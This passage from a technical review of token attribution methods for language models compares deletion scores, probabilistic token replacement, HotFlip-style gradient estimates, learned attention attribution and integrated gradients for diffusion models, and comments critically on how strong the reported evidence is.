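If each deletion removes only one unit and the fit has no penalty term, the fit is exact. Each unit's score is then the drop caused by deleting it, which is a flip effect for the direct route. Scoring a response of 150 units takes about 150 forward passes and doesn't require generating new text.

To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the earlier units together, highest-ranked first, and measured the area under the curve of falling log probability. On grade-school math problems, two of the four models gave these results, where higher is better:

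| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231 | 167 |
| AttriCoT, single and paired deletions | 232 | 168 |
| Blocking attention to one sentence at a time | 196 | 161 |
| Asking a 120-billion-parameter model for a ranking | 136 | 72 |

AttriCoT with single deletions beat the attention-blocking method in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. The test favors AttriCoT, however, because both its scores and the test measure how deletions change the log probability of the original text. The results show that single deletions predict the order of importance for joint deletions fairly well, but not what the model would write if it continued without the deleted step. The comparison also includes no gradient method.

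Deletion can also violate the validity condition. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studies a softer test that randomly sets word embeddings to zero, with probabilities based on the attribution scores. This can violate the condition too, because a zeroed embedding isn't a real word. Attribution methods with higher average scores could also look better in this test just by keeping more words, so the paper adjusts the scores until every method keeps the same expected number.

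### Replacing a prompt token with every other token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare a prompt token with all its possible replacements. The score is

log [ P(response | prompt) / Σᵥ P(v | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with v) ]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight P(v | rest of prompt) is how likely the model considers v given the words on both sides, so implausible replacements hardly count. Suppose "rain" and "sun" are equally likely. The response "wet, yes" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after "rain" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 after "sun", so the score for "rain" is log(0.81/0.445) = 0.60.

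This score includes the influence of "rain" on the middle token, because "wet" is part of the response. If we treated "wet" as part of the prompt, the score would be only 0.01. But the score concerns one exact wording, so a replacement that led the model to the same answer in different words would count as a large change.

Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. On four measures of faithfulness, it was usually better than or close to five other methods, two of them based on gradients. The comparison used only seven prompts, so it is weak evidence for any ranking. They also replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generated new responses. The models gave the original response less often when the replaced token had a high score. In one case, the scores suggested that "Sentence" would work better than "Passage" as a label in the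 prompt, and making that change turned a muddled response into a coherent one.

The method needs a forward pass for every replacement at every position. A 30-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 require 1.5 million passes. A gradient can estimate all of these results from one backward pass. The idea goes back to HotFlip, a 2018 method by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues for text classifiers. For replacing token a with token b, the estimate is

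change ≈ (embedding of b − embedding of a) · gradient at a

This extends the slope at the current word in a straight line to the new one. In the umbrella example, with r as the embedding, it estimates that replacing "rain" with "sun" lowers the probability of "wet, yes" by 0.81, and the real fall is 0.73. For the log probability, the estimated fall is 1.0 and the real fall is 2.3. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on which quantity we differentiate. Nguyen found that this choice also matters in practice, with rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between prompt-token scores for a token's probability, its log probability and its logit (the raw score before the softmax).

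It is less clear how well the estimate predicts the effects of real swaps in large language models. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested a related gradient score against the effects of removing random sets of tokens or sentences. On three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gradient score consistently did worse than a weighted sum of attention weights whose coefficients were learned from earlier removals. Learning the coefficients took the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new text then took less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. The result doesn't settle how well gradients predict swaps, because the score tested adds up absolute values and so ignores both the sign of the effect and the direction from one word to another. Until someone measures how accurately swap gradients predict real swaps in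 a given model, the safest way to use them is to pick a shortlist of replacements and then run the model on each one.

### Text that fills in gradually

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over a series of steps, in no fixed order. Tokens filled in early influence later ones, so the prompt again affects later tokens indirectly. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies integrated gradients at each step and at chosen layers. The integration path runs from a masked prompt to the real one, while the tokens filled in so far stay fixed. The scores for a step therefore measure the prompt's direct effect on that step and omit its effect through the earlier tokens.

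Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on a model with 355 million parameters. In logic puzzles that require a chain of facts, the method gave higher scores to facts on the correct chain, about equally in the 286 cases where the model answered correctly and the 69 where it didn't. They conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly. But the scores could also be similar because they miss whatever caused the failures.

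The number of points on the path is another concern. Aswal and Hudelot checked completeness with 1,000 points on a single run, where the error was below 1%, but used 12 points for the main experiments. On a different diffusion model, Nguyen found a completeness gap of 88% with 8 points and 18% with 256. Aswal and Hudelot describe their attributions as hypotheses and leave the interventions that would test them to future work.
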